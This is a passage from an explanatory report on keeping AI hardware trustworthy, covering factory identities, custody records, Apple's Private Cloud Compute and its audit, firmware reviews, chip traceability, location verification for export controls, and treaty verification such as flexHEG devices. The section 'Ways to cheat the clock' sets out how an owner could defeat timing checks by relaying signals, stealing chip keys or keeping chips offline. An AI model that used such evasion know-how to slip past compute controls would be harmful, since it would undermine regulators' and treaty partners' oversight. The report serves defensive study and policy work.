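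The signed list can be wrong, because a factory that unknowingly fits a counterfeit part will still list the genuine one. The comparison also works only for parts that can report a serial number. An interposer like the one in the Battering RAM attack has none, and the memory module behind it would report the expected number.

### Identities from the factory

A chip can get its identity before packaging. Digital Content Protection (2025), which licenses copy protection for video, describes how an outside test company can create a device's key while testing and sorting individual chips. The chip can derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, or generate a random seed internally. Alternatively, the factory can load a key that Intel's key facility made in advance. A loaded key has existed outside the chip, so the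 buyer has to trust everyone who handled it.

The maker then certifies the matching public key. A dishonest employee could try to add a key that belongs to no chip. A simple defence is to compare the number of certificates with the number of working chips. If a batch contains 1,000 working chips and the maker has issued 1,003 certificates for it, the maker needs to explain the extra three. A buyer cannot make this comparison but can ask whether the maker does.

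The maker can also send the buyer a list of the identities of the devices in an order. This would expose a used GPU, which passes ordinary attestation but would not be on the list for a new order.

### In transit and on arrival

A chain-of-custody record shows who held a device, where and when. Each person who takes charge of a crate adds the time, the place and the numbers on its seals. Inspectors should look more closely at a crate that spent nine days on a three-day route.

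The custody record contains only what the people handling the crate wrote down. NSA staff repacked the boxes they opened, and someone covered the anti-tampering tape on the New Jersey shipment. Seal numbers are therefore more useful if the factory sends them to the buyer separately. The buyer can also compare the custody record with the freight company's tracking data, since a forger would have to change both.

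Custody records should continue after installation because an operator can move a certified workload to hardware in an uncontrolled place without attestation revealing it, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out.

When the server arrives, staff can weigh the crate, check the seals and look inside. Weighing might reveal a missing tray, but a one-gram implant would add only 0.0006 percent to the weight of a DGX B300. Staff should power the server on for the first time on an isolated network, because the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts as soon as it has electricity and, if compromised, could attack other machines.

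Operators can then reinstall every firmware item from the maker's signed files and request measurements from the roots of trust. The BMC's list of versions is not enough, since the iLOBleed implant reported successful updates that had never happened. Some parts cannot produce signed measurements, so operators have to read out the firmware stored on them another way or rely on the reinstallation.

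The length of the test period determines which faults it finds. If a GPU makes an error on average once in 100 hours of heavy load, a 48-hour test has a 38 percent chance of exposing it, and a week-long test has an 81 percent chance. A week is about 0.4 percent of a five-year working life, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend testing a server that will join a large training run. The test period also leaves time for the tests that could expose an unlocked mining card. But ByteDance found that some faults appear only after months of service, so servers need later tests even after a long acceptance test.

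### The operator's own certificate

Once a device passes its acceptance checks, the operator can issue its own certificate for it. An unfinished draft from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, describes how. The device proves its identity once with the maker's certificate, and the operator then signs one of the device's public keys. From then on, the operator's systems accept only the operator's certificates.

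This limits the damage if someone steals the maker's signing key. A thief could certify fake GPUs in the maker's name, but the operator's systems would reject them. Fakes could still get through if they arrived after the theft but before anyone discovered it, because the operator relies on the maker at enrolment. The draft suggests also using other evidence at that point, which the custody record and inspection can provide.

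The method can also protect against stolen factory secrets. Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, can derive a key from two inputs:

`device key = KDF(factory secret, operator's random number)`

The operator writes the random number into the chip's fuses when the device arrives. Someone who copied the factory secret earlier cannot calculate the new key without that number.

During enrolment in SPDM 1.3, a request for a new certificate carries only the new key's signature, so the operator cannot tell which device sent it. An intruder on the connection could submit their own key. The draft adds a nonce and a second signature from a key the operator already trusts.

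### Repairs and new tenants

A replacement GPU has a different identity, so the operator has to remove the old GPU from its list and run the arrival checks on the new one. A server that returns from repair with its original GPUs also needs checking, because a technician may have had access to the BMC, the DPUs and the memory slots. Google's signed machine policies cover this step, because each repair leads to a new policy.

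When a customer returns a rented server, the operator has to clear the GPUs' memory and the drives, reinstall the firmware and take new measurements. As a further check, the next customer can issue their own certificate for a key that depends on the owner's settings and the first firmware to run that can be changed. If either changes, the server can no longer use that key, and the certificate stops working without anyone having to revoke it.

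The certificate works again if the device returns to its earlier state. An intruder could install altered firmware on Tuesday and restore the original on Thursday, and the device would pass on Friday. Operators therefore need to log and investigate failed checks, even when the next check succeeds.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published the fullest account of a company combining these checks. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and began on servers that Apple built around its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, describes this process:

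1. During manufacture, staff make an inventory of each server's components and take high-resolution images of them.
2. They seal the server and activate a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's chip. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

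Independent sources make the process harder to cheat. Someone who adds a chip to a board in a warehouse and edits the shipping record would still have to get past the factory's images and the tamper switch. Dummy servers like those in the Supermicro-linked case would fail at the last step.

If someone altered a part before Apple took the images, the part would still match them. The images are also unlikely to reveal a Trojan inside a chip, and Apple gives no detection rate. Few operators could copy the whole process, because Apple designs its own chip, server and operating system, whereas a buyer of a DGX B300 depends on dozens of suppliers for the same information.

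Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might still compromise a few servers, so it tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose data those servers receive. A device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. The system that selects the group does not know who the user is, and an outside company hides the user's internet address.

Apple doesn't publish the numbers, but if there were 10,000 servers and 50 in each group, one compromised server could decrypt about one request in 200. An attacker would need about 140 compromised servers for an even chance of decrypting a particular request, and each server would have to get past the checks on arrival.

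In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company records all the Google hardware in the service in a ledger whose entries can be added but not changed. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent makers.

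These measures address forged reports like those in the TEE.fail attack. If users' devices accept only machines in the ledger, a key extracted from an unlisted computer is useless. An attacker could still try to extract a key from a listed machine, but would need to get into Google's building and defeat a second root of trust. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google have made the host software open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

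### What Apple's auditor tested

Apple also paid the accounting firm EY to examine the process, and EY issued a SOC 3 report. This is one of the System and Organization Controls reports that American accountants issue. The company's managers state that their controls worked, and the accountant gives an opinion. The better-known SOC 2 report lists each test and its result, and customers usually receive it in confidence. A SOC 3 report is shorter and omits that list.

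EY examined the controls over the provisioning system, which turns a delivered server into a certified one, for the period from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. In an opinion dated 25 June 2026, it concluded that the controls were effective and gave reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments. These include keeping a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life and confirming that each server contains authentic, untampered Apple chips.

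Apple issues the certificates in a "ceremony" that may cover thousands of servers at once. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part. They confirm that they have an approved version of an automated toolkit, which then runs five checks on each server. A server that fails any check gets no certificate. The toolkit also requests each server's measurements and compares them with approved values in a public log. Other controls confirm that the offline devices holding Apple's signing keys have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. This is a version of the counting check described above.

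A toolkit that is faulty or built to deceive could report a pass for every server. To guard against this, the toolkit can run one check on one server and print the web addresses it consulted, so that a person can repeat the check by hand.

The audit leaves out several things that matter for hardware integrity:

- Apple rents some of its space from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not test those companies' physical security. Apple instead reviews their audit reports once a year. It expects them to withdraw a departing worker's access within 24 hours and keep camera images for 90 days, which would be too short if staff found an implant a year after someone planted it.
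- EY gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services or on the company's wider cybersecurity.
- The audited period ended before Apple announced the extension to Google's data centres.

EY also warns that controls may miss flaws in the manufacturer's design of a component, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means. The notice at the front of the report limits its intended readers to Apple, some of its business customers and members of a research programme. Anyone else must agree not to rely on the report.

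An earlier report by EY reached the same conclusion for 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025. Together, the two reports cover 21 months without a gap. They are good evidence that Apple had a demanding process and followed it, and a much better basis for trust than the "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro indictment. But EY tested controls, and its opinion doesn't cover how many altered servers the images and checks would miss.

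### S.A.F.E. reviews of firmware

The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme examines products, particularly their firmware. According to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), Microsoft and Google helped start it because cloud companies had been hiring their own experts to audit suppliers' firmware. Suppliers faced overlapping reviews, and other customers never saw the results. Under S.A.F.E., a supplier hires one approved reviewer and can share the result with everyone.

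Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) defines three scopes, each adding harder attacks:

| Scope | What reviewers examine | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and design | A password left in the firmware |
| 2 | Boundaries between components | A part that trusts another part's data too readily |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | A power glitch that skips a signature check |

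Reviewers mainly read source code. They publish a signed summary that lists the known vulnerabilities and identifies the firmware by its hash. An operator can compare that hash with the one a device reports through attestation to learn whether an outsider has reviewed the version it is running. Someone still has to confirm that the source code the reviewers read produces the firmware file with that hash.

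Every production version of the firmware needs a review, although later reviews focus on what has changed. If each of the 21 firmware items in a DGX B300 had three releases a year, that one server model would need 63 reviews a year.

The reviews can find serious problems. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a device where an unclear boundary between the main system and the trusted execution environment let an attacker use one to exploit the other. On another device, they quickly showed that disturbing the main chip could plausibly bypass secure boot. They wrote for NCC Group, an approved reviewer that has also published its audit of the open-source Caliptra firmware. AMD and SK hynix were early participants, with review summaries for an AI accelerator and a storage drive.

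The programme gives no pass or fail verdict, and the supplier decides whether to publish the summary. The supplier can also keep a serious flaw out of the summary while engineers repair it, typically for up to 90 days. If a device has no published summary, a buyer can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the supplier disliked the result. The supplier also pays the reviewer. To protect quality, the programme puts new reviewers on probation for a year, can withdraw its approval, and excludes reviewers that the supplier controls or that have ties to sellers of exploits.

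Buyers can make firmer demands by requiring a companion standard, S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that version 1.0 appeared in January 2026 and sets security requirements for each type of device. These include firmware signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later. NVIDIA's current network cards and BlueField-3 DPU use SPDM 1.1, so they would not meet the measurement requirement. A device can miss a requirement if the reviewer explains why it is still secure. S.O.L.I.D. also requires suppliers to publish the S.A.F.E. summary, which is otherwise optional. The article promotes Keysight's review service, and Keysight benefits if buyers adopt both schemes.

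Even a Scope 3 review, which can include attacking real hardware, tests a product's design on a few samples. It gives a buyer no information about whether someone altered the particular chip that arrived.

### Tracing individual chips

Chip traceability aims to link each delivered chip to the factories and people that made it. Industry participants named it their top goal at a NIST workshop in April 2025, and NIST held another meeting on it on 27 January 2026. The agenda in NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists speakers from cloud companies, carmakers and government, and a panel with AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm.

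Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft spoke about admitting secure chips to their data centres. According to NIST, they argued that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic, because customers depend on it for confidentiality and integrity, and that the companies cannot do this alone. Google and Microsoft, the two largest sponsors of S.A.F.E., therefore still need better information from chip makers.

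In *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report that companies would agree on standards and shared terms, but few wanted to replace their internal systems or expose proprietary data. The companies also disagreed about who should pay. The paper also notes that advanced packages may combine pieces of silicon from several suppliers, so a buyer has to trace a network of companies for one part. AI accelerators already have this problem because they share a package with memory from another maker.

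Cloud and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data each record should contain, and to hold a trial six months later. Government participants wanted to develop hardware bills of materials further by 2028 or 2029. NIST planned to build a prototype and probably hold another workshop in spring 2027. Until a common system exists, operators have to negotiate for records with each maker.

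Supply-chain records can be stronger than paper forms. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), a summary from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD. Each manufacturing step would leave a permanent record, cryptography would tie the records to the finished chip, and outsiders would audit them. SEMI's claim that this prevents Trojans from being inserted is too strong, because a factory that altered a chip's masks could still sign accurate records of every other step, and all the signatures would be valid.

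Traceability records would be most useful after a laboratory found a Trojan in a GPU. They could identify every other GPU made from the same masks or wafer, and the data centres that had them, so that operators could remove those machines first.

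## Proposals for checking hardware whose owner is not trusted

An operator that checks its own fleet controls the building, and its staff can open any server without warning. Outsiders rarely have these advantages. The US government, for example, wants to know whether an accelerator sold to a company in Malaysia is still there. A state that had agreed to limit its AI development would want to know whether the other side's chips were doing only what the treaty allowed. In both cases, the machine's owner could answer most easily but may lie.

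The owner supplies the electricity and the network connection and employs the staff who escort inspectors. Even an honest owner has reason to refuse full access, because its servers hold valuable models and customers' data.

The outsider's task is easier in one respect, though, because a late discovery can still be useful. A company gains little from learning that its model has already been stolen, but a regulator can refuse further sales, and a treaty partner can stop limiting its own development. Proof that someone opened a device may therefore be enough, even if nobody learns what they did inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. The discovery still has to come in time, since a yearly inspection might find the broken seal long after a forbidden three-month training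 run had finished.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends checking a chip's location by timing a signal. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, as in attestation, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. The report recommends this over having the chip report its GPS position because GPS signals can be faked for as little as $200.

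Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres a second. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

`maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2`

If a chip answers a message from a landmark server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre on the round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. With several servers, each measurement gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

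*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls response time one-sided evidence, because the owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick answer shows that the chip is near, while a slow one shows almost nothing, because a GPU in Singapore with a congested connection looks the same as a GPU in Beijing. The verifier therefore has to demand proof that the chip is in a permitted place and investigate when an answer is slow or missing.

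The usefulness of this method depends on geography. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a GPU in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A limit of 10 milliseconds would rule it out and still leave plenty of room for slow connections from GPUs that really are in Singapore. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the limit for a landmark there would have to be 1.4 milliseconds to rule out GPUs in China.

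Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports measured limits of 79 kilometres for a B200 GPU with nearby landmarks and 298 kilometres for an older V100 whose nearest landmark was farther away.

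Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary version has already worked on NVIDIA's H100.

### Ways to cheat the clock

Honest answers vary in speed, so the verifier has to accept some slow ones. An owner could move a GPU to a forbidden place, forward the landmark's messages over a private cable, and hide the extra distance in that allowance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the distance an owner can hide:

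`hidden distance = signal speed × (time limit − fastest honest answer) / 2`

Each millisecond between the verifier's time limit and the fastest answer lets an answer be relayed 100 kilometres without detection. In a simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, this gap was 39.28 milliseconds, or about 3,900 kilometres. A 5G service designed for short delays cut it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, and the verifier rejected every answer relayed over 300 kilometres. The proposal is to put the radio in the same package as the GPU, so that the owner's software and network never handle the messages.

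The proposed time limit rejects about one honest answer in 1,000, so a rule that permanently locked a chip after a single late answer would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. The proposed alternative gives the chip a short lease after each successful check and flags it after nine failures in 1,000 checks. All of these results come from simulations with one chip per radio cell and no other traffic.

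Private cables can make a chip seem closer than it is. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a verifier might assume an effective speed of 100,000 kilometres a second and conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip that a chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip on a direct private fibre could be twice as far away. The verifier can avoid this mistake by using the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second, but this makes the circles of possible locations larger. Even that speed is too low for microwave links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light and would allow a distance of about 1,500 kilometres.

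Stealing the chip's key is more serious, because a small computer beside the landmark could then respond as if it were the chip. The TEE.fail team extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors but not from an NVIDIA GPU. A smuggler would have to extract a separate key from every chip, which makes the attack more practical for a state than for a dealer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by measurable differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

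The simplest way to evade a timing check is to keep the chip offline. Timing checks also cannot locate a chip during shipping or storage, because the chip must be running and connected to respond. IAPS therefore recommends a central register of chips, so that a regulator would notice which ones had stopped responding.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests for chips that respond suspiciously or not at all. The regulator would pick serial numbers, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because staff running a fleet of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45 percent a year, but that may be optimistic. By the sampling formula used earlier for inspections, an owner of 80,000 GPUs would have to return 299 of them, or 0.37 percent, for a 95 percent chance of revealing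 that 1 percent were missing. Doing this once a year would nearly double the number of GPUs that staff have to remove.

### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers could choose to install. An open-source program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA. Every day the software also requests a signed report from each GPU, which NVIDIA's attestation service checks. According to NVIDIA, this check works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100 and H200, the older Hopper-generation GPUs in several of the smuggling cases.

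On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep inspecting customers' sites. According to Voltgrid News, the company has not given a start date or said what happens to a customer who refuses.

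Fleet Intelligence is the only one of these proposals in wide commercial use, but it is weak against a dishonest owner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that whoever operates the server can disable or remove the program. A valid report proves that the GPU is genuine, but NVIDIA's technical description does not explain how the service would confirm the GPU's location. Avellar and Grunewald say NVIDIA is developing a method that times signals to its own servers.

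The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify.

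The bill is close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet released the final text, which Eastland expects to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

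That choice matters more than the deadline. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound, since the dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly fooled visits of this kind. A requirement that companies could meet with scheduled audits alone would add little.

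### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it computes. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device called a flexHEG that could report on both. It would work as follows:

1. The maker seals one or more accelerators, with all their memory, inside an enclosure together with a small guarantee processor.
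2. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect and encrypt it.
3. The guarantee processors in a cluster combine their records and sign a single statement, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing. The owner does not have to reveal the model or the exact amount.
4. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It could also blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

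Erasing the keys protects secrets and leaves evidence, because the device can no longer sign and fails its next check. An attacker would have to open the enclosure to insert an interposer between the accelerator and its memory, like those that tapped encrypted memory in the laboratory. Petrie and colleagues keep the erasing circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Blowing fuses seems a poor choice for ordinary data centres, where a faulty sensor could destroy a working accelerator.

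The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might stop working outside a permitted region, or encrypt a model so that only approved devices could use it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the accelerator unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly.

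Everyone who relies on the device has to trust the guarantee processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public and its supply chain monitored. Laboratories could image samples to check that the factory followed the design. This would be easier for a simple processor made on an older process than for a modern GPU, but the processor would have to be fast enough to handle the GPU's traffic.

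The flexHEG exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex their rules can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to two years to develop a version that sits beside the chip and handles location, plus a year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. New accelerators with better built-in security would take at least two years. Fitting devices to existing chips also requires finding those chips, and some are missing.

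### Checking a treaty in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that the research organisation RAND published in 2025, accepts that any single method may fail. It divides the task into confirming that declared work follows the rules, confirming that known data centres do no undeclared work, and confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre. It then proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

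| Layer | What it would do | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record and sign what each accelerator runs | Basic features are on sale, but confirming a whole workload is unsolved |
| Network taps | Copy traffic between accelerators and compare it with the declared work | Neither the analysis nor suitable taps are ready |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Estimate total computing and compare it with the declared amount | The estimates and tests for faked records need research |
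| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Question staff about their work | Methods exist, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use for other treaties |

In the chip layer, signed boot would restrict the accelerator to system software that both sides had examined. That software would record the code, model and data, and the chip would sign the record, producing a workload certificate. The owner could still try to disguise forbidden work as permitted work, and RAND's researchers list detecting this as an open problem.

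The sensor layer works more like an audit. If power readings suggest that a cluster ran at 80 percent of its capacity but the declared work accounts for only 50 percent, the owner has to explain the difference. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run on a separate cluster that both sides trust. For this check to work, untampered machines would have to give matching results, as ByteDance's do when the company replays training steps.

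Every technical layer depends on sound hardware. RAND's researchers want laboratories to scan chips and compare them with the design code, but they list the software for that comparison as an unsolved problem. Rival governments would also need the maker's design files, and the imaging experiments described earlier covered only much older chips.

Cameras could watch the machines between visits. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers. Because a data centre's owner might replace the live picture with an AI-generated one, they recommend cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, with each camera in view of another, and laser scanners that detect movement independently. The agency's type of camera is not commercially available.

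Cameras and taps help only at sites that inspectors know about. Nuclear inspectors who concentrated on known facilities missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and their agency later broadened its methods. The personnel layers are the best protection against a hidden data centre because building one takes many people. RAND's researchers think owners could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

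### Objections and answers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could track its chips, although they put nothing in writing. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who thinks the firmware update would not take much work. The H100 prototype supports him on the basic method, but nobody has shown that it can withstand attacks by a determined state.

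Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Timing checks cannot distinguish these cases, so they can't replace checks on customers who rent GPUs remotely. They can still help determine whether smugglers have moved the chip to China.

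The hardest objection is that a control that reassures the US government looks like a weakness to a Chinese or Saudi buyer, who cannot be sure what else the firmware does. China's regulator cited a US location-tracking proposal when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20. A control can also give criminals a new target. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, the GPU stops computing when its lease runs out, so anyone who jammed the radio signal could halt a data centre.

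Supporters answer that the bill rules out the most dangerous features. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause under which the law requires no mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". IAPS adds that its method lets owners make claims about their chips' location and does not allow secret monitoring.

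These answers are fairly convincing for a feature that only reports, especially if outsiders can read its code. They don't settle the matter for a buyer who fears that a later firmware update could add a kill switch, since a kill switch that isn't required may still be allowed. They also don't apply to flexHEGs that enforce rules. For such controls, RAND's researchers recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, so that no government could shut down another's chips on its own. This would not protect a buyer whose government was not one of those parties.

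## Which teams are responsible, and for what

Most proposals for outside control of AI hardware have not been put into practice, so the companies that buy and run the hardware do the daily work of checking it. Few AI labs publish how they divide this work. Their job advertisements are some of the best public evidence, because labs have to describe a specialist's duties in order to hire one.

### Duties in job advertisements

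OpenAI's Host Assurance team is responsible for hosts, the machines that run other programs. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Host Assurance*, the team establishes trust in a machine before it may do production work. It follows each machine from delivery and installation until the machine is ready to join the system that assigns jobs. The team issues certificates, runs attestation, and checks the delivered hardware and firmware against the vendor's claims. It then watches for drift, meaning any later departure from the approved state.

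An earlier advertisement, OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance*, covered only physical servers, while the newer one also covers virtual machines. In the earlier one, OpenAI wanted deep expertise in a field such as firmware security or attestation. In the newer one, it lists such experience as useful but optional and puts more emphasis on on-call duty, staged releases and tested recovery. The advertisements may describe two different jobs on one team, but they would also differ in this way if the checks had become a service that every new server depends on.

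A different group handles the machines that OpenAI designs itself. OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* is responsible for their security from early design to production. The engineer works out how someone might attack the hardware, turns the answers into requirements for contract manufacturers, and collects test evidence for the launch decision. The job also covers factory-loaded keys, debug port locks, BMC access, returned parts and decommissioning. OpenAI can ask for much more here because it can change the design before anyone builds the machine.

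Anthropic's equivalent role, *Platform Hardware Security*, is closer to firmware engineering. The engineer designs secure boot for processors, BMCs, switches and smaller controllers, and builds attestation that runs from the root of trust up to the applications.

| | OpenAI, Host Assurance | OpenAI, first-party hardware | Anthropic, Platform Hardware Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Physical and virtual servers from several providers | Hardware that OpenAI designs | Physical servers, switches and their controllers |
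| Before delivery | Not listed | Requirements and tests for manufacturers | Security requirements for vendors |
| On delivery | Checks against vendor claims, certificates | Identity and enrolment | Not listed |
| In service | Attestation, drift detection, on-call support | Updates, recovery, security investigations | Monitoring, firmware analysis, attempts to break in |
| Repair and disposal | Not listed | Both | Not listed |
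| Condition about speed | Preserve "deployment throughput" | Not listed | No effect on training performance |

Job advertisements show which duties a company has assigned, but not how well anyone performs them. They don't include how many servers a team checks, how many fail, or whether the job is still vacant. If an advertisement omits a duty, someone else at the company may be responsible for it.

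None of these roles includes finding chips that compute incorrectly. The engineers who keep the fleet running probably do that work, like those who built the tests at Meta and ByteDance. In most labs, at least two teams are therefore responsible for hardware integrity, and an alarm may go to the wrong one.

### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights, sets out five security levels for judging such work, each for a stronger kind of attacker than the last. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

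The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and roughly averaged their opinions to estimate how feasible each attack is for each kind of attacker. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the estimates are informed judgements, not measurements.

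RAND's researchers also considered only the theft or copying of weights and left model integrity out of scope. A lab could therefore reach a high level on this scale while faulty GPUs corrupted its training runs without anyone noticing.

### The SL5 draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the top level into requirements and have added integrity and availability to its aims. They published version 0.1 in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI labs. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

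The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which every control has a code. These are the main ones for hardware integrity:

| Control | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SR-5(2) | Assess a sample of accelerators before accepting them | Size of the sample |
| SR-9 | Protect accelerators against tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data | The mechanism, which may include erasing secrets |
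| SR-10 | Inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically, for example with X-rays and electrical tests | How often, and how many machines |
| SR-11 | Keep counterfeits out by using lists of approved bidders and manufacturers | Whom to tell about a counterfeit |
| SR-13 | Keep an inventory of all suppliers, their products and their risk | How often to update it |
| PE-2(3) | Have two authorised people present at all times in protected areas, and escort everyone else | Whether private vetting can catch a state's agent |

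In the SR-5(2) assessment, engineers confirm that the accelerator keeps the server's processor out of protected memory, produces valid attestation reports and rejects unsigned firmware. A lab could follow the draft while testing only five accelerators. That sample is enough to reveal a feature that fails in every chip, but not to find one altered chip in a large delivery.

Under the two-person rule, a vendor's technician replacing a BMC would need a continuous escort from someone with the lab's highest clearance, and the lab would have to log everything the technician did. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for such a clearance, and suggest that labs may need the government's help.

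For inspection, counterfeits and supplier lists, the draft mostly refers readers to SP 800-161, NIST's supply-chain guide. It is more specific about accelerators, advising buyers to write the security features they need into purchase contracts before the chip's design is final, because nobody can add them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current products fall short because the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a TEE in the server's CPU, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

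Current best practice at leading AI labs does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute thinks that, on the present path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

### Who shares the responsibility

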